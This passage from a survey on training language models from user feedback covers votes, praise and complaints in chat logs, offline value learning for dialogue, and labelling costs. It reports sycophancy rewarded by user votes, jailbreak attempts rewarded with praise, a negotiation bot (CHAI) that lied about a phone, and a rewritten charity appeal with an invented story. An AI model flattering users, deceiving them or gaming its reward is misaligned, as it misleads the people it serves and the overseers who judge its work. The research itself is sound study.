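The A/B tests failed because they relied on votes, side-by-side preferences and usage, which measure much the same thing as the new training signal. If users reward flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and the test. A useful check has to measure something the training signal leaves out, such as how often the model endorses a false claim. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. A reasonable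 correction to the training is to limit the weight of user votes and repeat the sycophancy test whenever the mixture changes.

If a team had relabelled stored ChatGPT conversations with the same votes, the policy would have learned the flattery already in those conversations but wouldn't have searched for more effective kinds. New users also couldn't have complained until the trained model was released.

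### Praise and complaints in chat logs

Users also give feedback through their written reactions, which have different faults from votes. Liu and colleagues studied these reactions in two public chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS. The LMSYS conversations come from Chatbot Arena, so many of those users were testing models rather than trying to get something done.

The measured amount of feedback depends on how feedback is defined. In a hand-labelled sample of 34 WildChat conversations, 85 of the 86 user turns from the fifth onwards contained feedback. That count includes rephrased requests and requests for missing information. Peng and colleagues used a different scheme and found that most WildChat messages expressed no view of the response.

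Praise was an unreliable sign of quality. In both logs, the messages whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users thanked the model for complying with requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, these messages were also the lowest-quality prompts, and many were attempts to get round the model's safety training, in which users praised the model to encourage it to continue. A scorer that counts praise as success would therefore train a model to comply with requests it should refuse.

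The researchers then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the logs. One method, KTO, learns from single responses labelled good or bad, and here the labels came from users' praise and complaints. The other methods had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, which the models then imitated. The results for WildChat were:

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
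|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, labelled by praise or complaint (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random messages | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to messages whose first answer drew a complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers to the same kind of message, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

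Training on new answers written using the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn questions. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, it gave much worse results than training on the other new answers. The labels alone helped Mistral and slightly hurt Vicuna on WildBench. With labels from LMSYS, Vicuna's score fell further, to 21.3. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following instructions.

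Don-Yehiya and colleagues dispute the idea that such feedback is too noisy to use. In real conversations, a strong model fixed the problem the user had complained about in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. For a weaker model, the figures were 53% and 26%. They attribute the apparent noise to the evaluation, since AI judges often miss the correction. Judges also miss more corrections when the model needed the feedback to make them. When the strong model judged pairs in which only one answer had fixed a planted error, it chose correctly 87.7% of the time if it could have fixed the error unaided, but 72.2% if it had needed the complaint.

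This weakens one piece of evidence against user feedback. When Liu and colleagues compared new answers, a reward model that wasn't given the user's complaint preferred the answer written with the complaint only 19% of the time, while one that was given it preferred that answer 48% of the time. The finding doesn't overturn the training results, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions of single answers and didn't train a model on them. WildBench and MT-Bench also both use an AI judge, and the same data helped on MT-Bench.

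A team can check its log by reading a few hundred praised responses and counting how many it would want the model to repeat. The obvious correction is to remove praise that follows harmful requests. People should also check a sample of the fixes made in response to complaints, since an AI judge may have the same weakness that caused the original error.

### Silence and uneven reactions

Most responses draw no reaction from users, but that doesn't mean users disliked them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study this problem for actions such as copying an answer. A copy appears in the log only if the user liked the answer and was also inclined to copy it. That inclination depends on the kind of response. People copy facts into documents, but they rarely copy a friendly conversation, even if they enjoyed it.

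Suppose 60% of factual answers please their users, who copy half of the answers they like, and 80% of casual replies please their users, who copy only 5% of the replies they like. Users then copy 30% of all factual answers and 4% of all casual replies. A scorer that treats every uncopied response as bad would rate the factual answers more than seven times as highly, although users liked the casual replies more often. Of the responses it treated as bad, 43% of the factual answers and 79% of the casual replies had pleased their users. Meta's heart classifier could have made the same error.

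Wang and colleagues train one model to estimate whether the user liked a response and another to estimate whether the user would have reacted. They count each silent response as partly liked and partly disliked, in proportion to those estimates. On three preference datasets, the resulting reward models explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in true preferences, against 12%, 15% and 55% for models that treated silence as dislike. Policies trained with the new reward models also did better on safety tests. However, the researchers simulated the user reactions from known labels, and their proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the estimated proportions are correct.

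Real logs may not contain enough information to get those proportions right. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, but 1% of satisfied users vote, compared with 10% of dissatisfied ones. Out of 1,000 users, 8 vote up and 20 vote down, a 29% approval rate. The same counts would result if 29% of users were satisfied and everyone were equally likely to vote, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the votes alone. The votes on the MIT chatbots were subject to this uncertainty and, because they were sparse, to ordinary sampling noise as well.

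*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) used simulations at Cisco to test a way of estimating quality from user votes. The method groups conversations by topic, estimates quality within each topic, and weights the topics by how often they occur rather than by how many votes they draw. A plain average of the votes was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Without outside information about voting habits, the method was off by 22 to 33 points. With rough figures for how often positive votes arrive and how heavily negative votes outnumber them, its error fell to between 4 and 13 points.

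A direct survey gives better outside information. The team picks conversations at random, whether or not anyone voted, and asks those users what they thought. Comparing their answers with the votes shows how often satisfied and dissatisfied users vote on each kind of response. In the example, the survey would show voting rates of 1% and 10%. Dividing 8 by 0.01 and 20 by 0.10 gives 800 satisfied users and 200 dissatisfied ones, the true numbers. The team can also use these rates to weight individual votes in training, so that one thumbs-up counts as much as ten thumbs-down. If some users ignore the survey, a milder form of the problem returns, so the team should aim for a high response rate even if that means asking fewer people.

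## Conversations of several turns

The interaction in the three-response example ended after one response, so one score for A, B or C covered everything that mattered. In a longer conversation, each response also affects what the user writes next, so a team can't change one response in a transcript and keep the turns that follow it.

### Why an edited transcript stops making sense

Suppose a user tells a support bot that their printer has stopped working. The bot advises them to replace the cable. The user writes back that a new cable made no difference and that an orange light is blinking. The bot then tells them to refill the paper tray, and the printer works.

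A team reviewing this transcript decides that the bot should have begun by asking whether any lights were on. If the team replaces the cable advice with that question, the user's next message no longer fits, because it is about a cable that nobody has mentioned. A real user would probably have described the orange light straight away, and the bot could have solved the problem without the wasted repair, but the transcript doesn't include that conversation.

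The user's next message, o, has a probability P(o | x, y) that depends on both the conversation so far, x, and the response, y. The transcript contains one sample from this distribution for the stored response and none for any other. A team can still score the cable advice, since the user was reacting to it. Training is harder when it depends on what would have followed a different response.

RLHF has the same difficulty. A reward model can score the policy's new response to a stored conversation, but no user is there to reply to it, so continuing the conversation requires a live or simulated user.

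Later turns can also lose relevance even if no one edits the transcript. Once a policy has learned to ask about the lights, it will seldom have to respond to a user who has just bought a cable unnecessarily, but the second turn of this transcript trains it for that situation.

### Why single-response scores undervalue questions

Suppose half of these printers need a new cable and half need paper. A successful repair scores 1, each failed repair scores −0.3, and asking a question scores 0. If the bot guesses first and corrects itself when wrong, its expected total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.3 + 1), or 0.85. If it asks about the lights first and then gives the right advice, its total is 1.

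A scorer that counts only the immediate result of each response instead rates the guess above the question. The guess scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.3), or 0.35, while the question scores 0 because it repairs nothing. Training on these scores makes the model ask fewer questions, even though asking leads to better conversations.

In *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, an essay written soon after ChatGPT's release, Levine notes that ChatGPT gave compelling answers but almost never asked clarifying questions. He attributes this to training that aims for outputs people prefer, instead of treating each response as a step towards a goal. The essay offers no experiment to test this explanation, and preference training does not have to work that way, because a rater who thinks ahead can prefer a good question. In Anthropic's early data collection, however, crowdworkers chose between two responses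 before they saw where either would lead.

The reward-weighted methods described earlier deal with this by giving every turn the reward of the whole conversation. That credits a useful question when the conversation ends well, but also penalises it when a later mistake spoils the result.

### Joining good parts of different conversations

Value learning can score a good question separately from a later mistake. It uses the Q-learning update from the MIT chatbot studies, which adds the reward at each step to the highest value available afterwards. Here, though, an action can be a whole response, and the next state is the conversation after the user's actual reply.

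Suppose the store also holds a second conversation about the printer problem. This time the bot asks about the lights, and the user reports a blinking orange one. But the bot then recommends reinstalling the driver, which fails, and the user leaves. The total reward is −0.3, compared with 0.7 for the first conversation. Filtering for the better conversation would teach a model to start with the cable.

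If later rewards count in full (γ = 1), value learning combines parts of the two conversations, which researchers call stitching. In the first conversation, advising a user with a blinking orange light to refill the paper is worth 1. In the second, asking about the lights leads to that situation, so the question is also worth 1. The cable advice leads there too, but only after a failed repair, so its value is 0.7. The resulting policy asks about the lights and then recommends refilling the paper, a sequence that appears in neither conversation.

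Stitching works here only if the network represents the two situations similarly, even though one user has already replaced a cable. Levine suggests that pretrained language models make this plausible, because predicting text already requires some representation of things like a customer's mood. In the essay's example, one support expert calms angry customers but can't fix their problems, while another can fix the problems but lacks charm. A policy trained on both experts' conversations could learn to calm customers and fix their problems.

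### CHAI and implicit language Q-learning

*CHAI* applied value learning to haggling over second-hand goods. Its data came from pairs of crowdworkers who played buyer and seller for items advertised on Craigslist. The bot played the seller and received a reward of ten times the ratio of the sale price to the list price, or −20 if the negotiation ended in a rejection.

The system combined a language model, which proposed responses, with a value network, which scored them. The researchers generated five possible next responses in advance for each stored step, and each update took the maximum value over these five. This limited extrapolation error, because the value network never had to score arbitrary strings. Each update also used a buyer's recorded message, so the system did not have to invent the buyer's replies. The network estimated the value of a new proposal from similar recorded ones.

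In use, the language model proposed five messages, the system sampled five prices, and the value network scored all 25 combinations. The best version of CHAI closed 88.7% of its deals with five simulated buyers and earned an average of 67% of the list price, counting failed deals as zero. The same language model without value learning closed 32.9% and earned 21%. An earlier system with hand-designed negotiation moves closed 80.4% and earned 66%, almost as much as CHAI.

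Sixteen people negotiated with a simpler version of CHAI and rated it above the plain language model for coherence, staying on topic and resembling a human. The reward did not measure honesty. In one published conversation, CHAI told a buyer that a phone came with a charger and was a month old, though the advertisement mentioned neither.

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, removed the need to generate proposals during training. Their method, ILQL, estimates values token by token and learns from recorded tokens only. In place of the maximum over all possible next tokens, it uses a second estimate, V(s), which it fits by minimising

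|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, errors in both directions count equally and V is the average value of the recorded actions. A higher τ moves V towards the value of the best recorded action. After the user reports the orange light, the store holds one action worth 1 and one worth −0.3, so V is 0.35 with τ = 0.5 and 0.87 with τ = 0.9. As τ rises, V therefore approaches the maximum recorded value without any estimate for an action outside the data.

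To generate text, ILQL takes a model trained by imitation and multiplies each token's probability by exp(k · (Q − V)), where k sets how strongly the values change the probabilities. A small extra loss lowers Q for tokens that don't appear in the data, in case the imitation model proposes one.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on a game in which an agent asks questions to identify which picture another speaker is looking at. The agent lost a point for each turn before the picture could be identified. In a second version, it also lost two points whenever the other speaker said "yes" or "no", so it had to learn which questions would draw fuller answers. A third version extended that penalty to other uninformative replies, such as "I can't tell".

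| Training | Original reward | Penalty for "yes" and "no" | Penalty for all uninformative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Filtering | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| ILQL with τ = 0.5 | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL with higher τ | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

For the original reward, all four methods did about equally well, because the recorded questions were already nearly optimal. Value learning helped when the reward favoured questions that were less common in the data. Most of the gain over filtering came with τ = 0.5, which aims for the average recorded continuation. Aiming for the best one added 0.34 points in one version and 1.06 in the other. CHAI matched ILQL's score of −5.57 but took more than twice as long to produce a dialogue. The other speaker in these tests was a trained model, so the scores don't measure how people would respond to the questions.

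### Values for courtroom questions

In *Reward-on-the-Line*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) used value learning to train an agent to play a US Supreme Court justice. Their data were transcripts of 1,608 cases, averaging about 200 turns each. The reward for a justice's question depended on its relevance to the final decision, the cited laws and the object of the dispute. It also depended on how definite the attorney's answer was and whether the justice's next remark stayed on the subject.

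The method tries to prepare an agent for areas of law outside its training data. Lin and colleagues train several value networks and measure how often they choose the same response, both on the training cases and on cases from other areas. This needs no rewards for the other cases. They then fit a straight line

agreement on other cases ≈ k · agreement on training cases + b

and use it to change the training rewards. Every reward is multiplied by k, and the last reward in each conversation also gains b. They report better performance in unfamiliar areas of law, and in negotiations over unfamiliar kinds of goods.

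The reason for the improvement is unclear. The experiments use γ = 1, so the change turns a conversation's total reward R into kR + b and every exact value Q into kQ + b. If k is positive, the ranking of responses stays the same. Any benefit must therefore come from how the networks train on the rescaled numbers or from another part of the procedure.

The transcripts have the same problem as the edited printer conversation. Lin and colleagues had Llama 3 write additional questions for the networks to compare. Two of the reward's five parts depend on what followed a question, so they can't be calculated from the transcript for a question that no attorney was asked.

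### Hindsight regeneration

Stitching together good parts of different conversations works only if the dataset contains those parts. When even human speakers seldom succeed, as when asking strangers for money, a team may have to create good examples. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, by Hong and colleagues at Berkeley, does this in five steps.

1. GPT-3.5 reads a complete stored conversation and picks three places where the agent could have done better. It has an advantage over the original speaker, because it can see how the other person reacted.
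2. For each place, it writes a better turn. The system chooses one of the three at random, inserts it and discards the rest of the conversation.
3. A version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 100 of the original dialogues writes a new ending, playing both parts.
4. GPT-3.5 scores the new conversation.
5. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, trains with ILQL on the original and regenerated conversations together, five times as many as in the original dataset.

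In the printer example, the first two steps would replace the cable advice with a question about the lights, and the third would invent the user's answer. Language models without fine-tuning simulated users who were too agreeable and too formal, which made the rewritten turns look more successful than they should have. A second simulator, trained on the quarter of the dialogues with the lowest rewards, represented difficult users and generated some of the endings.

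The rewritten turns can introduce errors too. One published rewrite of a charity appeal added a story about a boy named Ahmad in Syria, which a charity would have to verify before using. The scorer rates a conversation by how much the person donates, so the rating doesn't depend on whether the story is true.

The study had two tasks. In one, the agent asked people to donate up to $2 to Save the Children. In the other, it counselled people with problems such as stress at work, and the reward was the fall in their negative emotion on a five-point scale. The original datasets held 1,017 donation dialogues and 1,053 counselling dialogues, all between people. Fifteen people tested the agents on each task, and the donation test also used 400 simulated conversations per agent.

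| Agent | Donation, real people | Donation, simulated people | Fall in negative emotion, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the best original dialogues | $0.31 | $0.42 | 1.1 |
| Imitation of the best regenerated dialogues | $0.35 | $0.51 | 1.4 |
| ILQL on dialogues generated from scratch | $0.52 | $0.64 | 1.1 |
| ILQL on hindsight regenerations | $0.57 | $0.85 | 1.7 |

In simulation, the full method clearly did best. It beat imitation of the regenerated dialogues, which suggests that value learning mattered. It also beat ILQL on dialogues generated from scratch, which suggests that starting from real conversations mattered. But prompted GPT-3.5 simulated the donors, and GPT-3.5 had also written and scored the new endings. A policy that had learned to persuade GPT-3.5 would do well in this test even if it could not persuade people.

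With real donors, the full method's agent led the next-best agent by 5 cents, but its donations had a standard deviation of 75 cents, so the difference could easily be chance. The counselling result is more encouraging, because real people gave the ratings and also found the agent the most helpful. However, they chose a problem from the original dataset to talk about, so the relief they reported may not match that of someone in distress.

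### Rewriting a response after the user replies

A user's next message can help correct the response before it, without anyone having to simulate the rest of the conversation. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* applies this idea in a method called reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). In about 27% of the user messages in WildChat, the user tries a request again and includes some feedback. In these cases, RLHI has a model rewrite the earlier response using the feedback, then trains the policy with DPO to prefer the rewrite to the original. The prompt also includes a persona, which is a language model's summary of the user's preferences based on their past conversations.

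To avoid training on the ChatGPT responses in WildChat, the researchers kept only the users' messages and had Llama 3.1 8B write new responses to them. This brought back the problem of invalid continuations, because the users' later messages were replies to ChatGPT's answers. For example, if ChatGPT's answer was too long and Llama's was not, the user's request for something shorter now follows an answer that was already short.

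A reward model removed rewrites that scored below the responses they replaced, and a further filter kept only high-quality examples. Training on the filtered data raised the win rate in a test based on WildChat users by 23.4 points, compared with 2.5 points for unfiltered data. The paper attributes the difference to noisy user data, but the mismatch between messages and new responses may also have contributed.

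A second version of RLHI uses requests that received no feedback. The policy generates 64 responses to each request, a reward model scores them based on the user's persona, and the policy learns to favor the highest-scoring response over the lowest. In the table below, an AI judge compares each model's responses with ChatGPT's original ones, considering the user's history.

| Training | Win rate |
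|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites without the original response or the feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites with both | 52.0% |
| Reward model without personas | 47.9% |
| Reward model with personas | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement came from rewriting without the user's feedback, which gained 13.8 points. Including the original response and the feedback added another 5.7. On AlpacaEval, which has no user histories, including them added only half a point. In a human study, ten people preferred each version of RLHI to the untrained model in more than 70% of comparisons. The paper describes its training data as fixed, since no user replied to the model during training.

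### Using dissatisfaction as the negative example

The 2025 paper *DRIFT* (unrelated to the weighting method of the same name described earlier) starts from the observation that users complain more often than they praise. In WildFeedback, a labelled set of WildChat conversations, about 12% of conversations contained dissatisfaction and 5% contained satisfaction. GPT-4 assigned these labels using criteria it had derived from conversations with thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

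DRIFT uses each disliked response as the rejected half of a DPO pair. The current policy writes the chosen half from a prompt that includes the user's complaint and an instruction to improve. After a round of training, the updated policy writes new chosen responses, while the rejected ones stay the same. DRIFT doesn't use a reward model to check that the chosen response is better, but assumes that it usually is because a real user disliked the rejected one.

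Two rounds of DRIFT on about 11,000 disliked responses raised the WildBench score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 48.7 to 51.7, and that of a 14-billion-parameter one from 55.1 to 58.3. A version of iterative DPO that generated two new responses for each pair, one using the user's complaint and one without it, lowered the scores to 46.2 and 51.4. In a longer DRIFT run, the smaller model's score peaked at 52.5 in the fourth round and fell to 51.2 in the fifth.

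The complaints seem to have helped mainly by identifying poor responses. DRIFT did almost as well when the researchers left the complaint out of the prompt for the fresh response. It also produced similar gains on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored the responses and no users were involved. Much of the benefit may therefore come from pairing a fresh response with a weaker stored one, which fits the DeepMind finding that offline pairs work better when one of the responses resembles the current model's own. The assumption that a fresh response is better was fairly safe here because the Qwen models were newer than the ChatGPT versions that wrote the disliked responses. It would be riskier for a team whose logs come from a stronger model than the one in training.

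### Comparing token probabilities before and after the reply

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, published in March, use the next message without rewriting anything. The same model calculates the probability of each token in the stored response twice, once from the conversation so far and once with the user's next message added to the prompt. The advantage of token yᵢ is

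log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

where o is the user's message. The policy update then uses these advantages in the usual way. Because the policy learns from its own better-informed predictions, the researchers call the method self-distillation.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a yes or no answer. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only yes or no. Suppose the probability of the comma after "YES" falls from 0.5 to 0.05 when the objection is added to the model's context. The comma's advantage is then log(0.05/0.5), or −2.3. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.80 to 0.88, its advantage is about 0.1. Training then discourages the unwanted explanation and leaves the answer almost unchanged, whereas a single low score for the whole response would have discouraged both.

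The prompt's wording matters because a model that only predicted which response came before the objection would make the faulty response *more* probable, since faulty responses provoke such objections. The prompt avoids this by presenting the objection as a future message and telling the model to use it as a guide.

The method also relies on the model's ability to interpret the user's next message. In the published examples, the advantages were close to zero when that message was unrelated, such as an arithmetic question after a request for an email, so some of the noise in user reactions has little effect. But the method cannot detect when a user is pushing the model towards harmful behaviour, as Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge.

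The training data came from 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which contained about 50,000 responses followed by another user message. Qwen3 8B improved on all five tests, for example from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following precise instructions. The 4-billion-parameter version gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. Training the 4-billion-parameter version to imitate the stored ChatGPT responses instead cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the improvement came from the users' messages and not from copying ChatGPT.

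In these tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the responses, so the policy was learning from other models' mistakes. The method suits a model's own new responses better, but the researchers tested that only with simulated users. The simulated user was a language model with a fixed preference, such as for short and casual answers, and it replied to each response. After 50 interactions, the trained policy beat its starting version in more than 85% of comparisons, and it adapted again when the preference reversed. Simulated users react to every response and express their preferences consistently, so a model would probably learn more slowly from real users.

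### What users think but don't write

All these methods depend on what users choose to write. To find out how much users leave out, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*, asked 1,058 people to note their thoughts privately while chatting with one of 20 models. Their 10,174 notes each gave either a reason for sending a message or a reaction to a response.

The user's next message was a poor guide to their private reaction. An AI judge rated how well the message covered the reaction, from 1 (no overlap) to 5 (full coverage), and the average was 2.0. Three leading models tried to infer the reaction from the conversation, including the next message where there was one, and their guesses averaged 2.5 for similarity to what the user had written. The users' private notes contained about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, while the messages in the same conversations showed only 450. Unspoken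 approval made up 72% of the reactions.

Jin and colleagues then used the dissatisfied cases to train Qwen3.5 4B on pairs of original and rewritten responses, as in RLHI. The model's style-adjusted win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 22.5% to 43.6% when the rewrites used the users' messages, and to 48.1% when they used the private notes. The notes yielded about twice as many cases, so the 4.5-point difference may reflect more data as well as better information about each response.

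The study's three models also predicted users' next messages. Their predictions scored 21.6 out of 100 for similarity to the real message when based on the conversation alone, and 30.6 when the models also had the notes. These scores are a reason for caution about any reward that depends on one simulated reply, though a simulator can be useful without predicting one person's exact message if its users behave like real ones on average. The notes also have limits, because writing down a reaction may change how people think and what they say next.

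### Where each method gets its information

All these methods belong in the bottom row of the earlier two-by-two table, because a formula or a model calculates the score, even when it does so from a person's words. The methods differ in who wrote the responses and in how much information the data contain about human reactions.

| Method | Responses | Source of the score | Human information |
|---|---|---|---|
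| *CHAI* | Stored | Formula based on the sale price | Negotiations between people and the deals they made |
| ILQL on the picture game (Snell and colleagues) | Stored | Automatic test of whether the picture is identifiable | Recorded questions and answers |
| *Reward-on-the-Line* (Lin and colleagues) | Stored, with extra candidates from Llama 3 | Formula | Court hearings and decisions |
| Hindsight regeneration | Stored, after a simulator has written new endings | Recorded outcomes for original dialogues, a language model for new ones | Original dialogues and outcomes, but no reactions to the rewritten turns |
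| RLHI with rewrites | Stored | User feedback, with a reward model as a check | Users' follow-up messages and histories |
| RLHI with personas | Fresh | Reward model | Users' requests and histories |
| *DRIFT* | Rejected ones stored, chosen ones fresh | GPT-4's reading of the user's reaction | Real complaints |
| Self-distillation (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | Stored with real users, fresh with simulated ones | The policy's own token probabilities | Users' next messages, in the stored data only |
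| *ThoughtTrace* (Jin and colleagues) | Stored | A language model's reading of private notes | Users' own accounts of their reactions |

None of these experiments trained a model on real users' replies to its own latest responses, as Cursor does with its code suggestions. The RLHI researchers expect such training to bring major gains over their fixed data but have not tested it.

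## What each route costs and when to choose it

For a model of modest size, compute is the smallest expense on either route. A team pays mainly for human judgements and engineers' time, and it also risks harming users with a bad model.

### Unit prices

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates the price of one human comparison at $1.30, based on dividing a 2022 study's crowdworker bill of at least $60,000 by the number of samples. This covers only labour, and the real price can easily be higher. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a difficult query, which would cost $2.33 at an assumed wage of $20 an hour.

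Discarding unreliable labels raises the price of the usable ones. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret the word "they", crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 labels. The researchers kept only the reliable workers' answers, so 100 usable labels cost $93.33. At the same rejection rate, comparisons that cost $1.30 each to collect would cost $2.96 per usable comparison.

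Machine labels are far cheaper than human ones. Banerjee and colleagues generated and judged pairs of responses for about one cent per pair at July 2026 prices. Judging accounted for nearly all of that cost because a 32-billion-parameter model voted 32 times on each pair. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) found a similar gap on the simpler task of labelling TikTok comments, where a human label cost $0.083 and a GPT-5.2 label cost $0.001.

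Renting an H100, a common AI chip, cost $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to a transaction index in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), while the median advertised price was $3.53. The price of one-year contracts had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

*Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports timings on eight H100s with UltraFeedback's 64,000 comparisons. Online DPO took 395 minutes, 337 of them spent generating and scoring responses. PPO took 936 minutes.

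### Three budgets for one project

Suppose a team wants to improve an 8-billion-parameter dialogue model using 64,000 prompts, each with two stored responses. It could collect 10,000 human comparisons and run RLHF, using online DPO for the policy update. It could instead score new responses with a published reward model, or relabel the stored pairs with an AI judge.

| Item | RLHF with new human comparisons | Fresh responses, published reward model | Relabelling with an AI judge |
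|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 comparisons (assumed number) at $1.30 | $13,000 | – | – |
| Training the reward model (assumed to take as long as training the policy) | $21 | – | – |
| Generating and scoring fresh responses: 45 GPU-hours at $2.74 | $123 | $123 | – |
| Judging 64,000 stored pairs, with 32 votes each | – | – | $636 |
| Training the policy: 7.7 GPU-hours | $21 | $21 | $21 |
| Human tests before release: 1,000 comparisons (assumed number) | $1,300 | $1,300 | $1,300 |
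| Engineering: 6, 5 and 4 weeks at $4,000 (all assumed) | $24,000 | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| Risk of a bad release: 2% chance of a $50,000 loss (assumed) | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $39,465 | $22,444 | $18,957 |

Human comparisons account for almost two-thirds of the difference between the most and least expensive budgets, and engineering accounts for nearly all the rest. Doubling the price of GPUs would add $165 to the RLHF budget, while raising the price of a comparison by two cents would add $220. If specialists paid $60 an hour spent 419 seconds on each comparison, the 10,000 comparisons would cost about $70,000.

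Fresh responses add only $123, a fifth of what the AI judge costs. A team that does without new human comparisons therefore saves little by also giving up fresh responses, unless doing so reduces engineering time. Engineering time is the least certain figure in the table, and relabelling might take longer for a team with a working RL system and untidy transcripts.

Computing costs matter more for large models. If they grow in proportion to the number of parameters, one RLHF run on a 400-billion-parameter model costs about $8,000, and ten trial runs cost more than $80,000. Human data also costs more at that scale. Lambert writes that getting the most out of it takes hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, plus repeated training and very detailed instructions.

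The risk depends on how often an untested model is released to users. All three budgets are based on one release. Training on users' live reactions requires a release for every round, so five rounds would raise the expected loss from $1,000 to $5,000. If one failure could cost $5 million, the expected loss per release would be $100,000, more than twice the largest budget in the table.

### Costs that someone else has paid

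Relabelling is cheap partly because other people have already done the human work. The language-model judges behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used the guidelines written for its human annotators and up to eight labelled examples for each new pair. A team that downloads the finished reward model pays nothing for that work, but it inherits those annotators' preferences and cannot question them.

The conversations also cost money to produce. If support agents earning $20 an hour spent six minutes on each of 64,000 conversations, the company has already paid $128,000 in wages. Those wages paid for customer support, so they don't belong in the training budget. But the $636 covers only the scoring, so a competitor without such an archive would have to spend more.

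### What the money buys

Banerjee and colleagues also compared the two kinds of data at equal cost. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with SFT and DPO, and an AI judge compared the models' outputs with reference responses. With machine-made data, helpfulness improved mostly within the first few hundred dollars of spending and then levelled off. Human comparisons needed more spending to have any effect, because $1,000 bought only 769 of them. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models were more helpful than they had been at their best with machine-made data.

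For summarisation, no model did better with human data than with machine-made data. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, reached a win rate of 59% with human data and 72% with machine-made data. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources generally gave worse results than spending it all on the better one.

All these models were trained offline, so the study doesn't show whether fresh responses are worth paying for. The human and machine-made datasets also contained different prompts and responses, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. An AI judge may favour models trained on another AI judge's choices, although the judge in this study agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other. Still, a team with only $1,000 for human judgements would probably do better to spend it on checking a scorer than on training data.

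### Mixtures that save on people or sampling

A team can reduce its labelling bill by using a reward model instead of people to judge responses after the first batch. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published an early open recipe for this in *RLHF Workflow*. They trained a reward model on public preference datasets, then ran three rounds of iterative DPO with 20,000 prompts each, training each time on all the pairs collected so far. Unlike in Anthropic's weekly rounds, the reward model rather than people judged the new responses.

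Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 10.2 on AlpacaEval 2 after SFT, 22.5 after offline DPO and 31.3 after the three rounds. Part of the last gain may come from the reward model's broad training data rather than from the fresh responses. Zhang and colleagues make this point about other comparisons in which the iterative method had more preference data than the offline one.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, keep people involved but ask them only about doubtful pairs. Their method works on stored responses:

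1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores both responses in each pair.
3. If GPT-4o's winner leads by a wide margin, the label stays. If it trails by a wide margin, the method reverses the label.
4. People label a batch of the doubtful pairs, starting next to the reversed ones.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the most reliable machine labels, with each human label counted four times. The cycle then repeats.

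Human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF's 161,000 pairs raised label accuracy to 89.6%, from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone. At $1.30 each, those human labels would cost about $12,600, compared with $209,000 for labelling every pair. A policy trained with DPO on the resulting labels beat the SFT model in 58.1% of comparisons, compared with 55.7% for a policy trained only on human labels. The summarisation dataset needed human labels for 7% of its pairs.

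The "human" answers in this experiment came from existing datasets, not new labelling. A reward model had first reversed the labels it disagreed with, which were 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in the summarisation data. These cleaned labels are probably more consistent than new judgements of difficult pairs would be, so a real project may need more than 6%.

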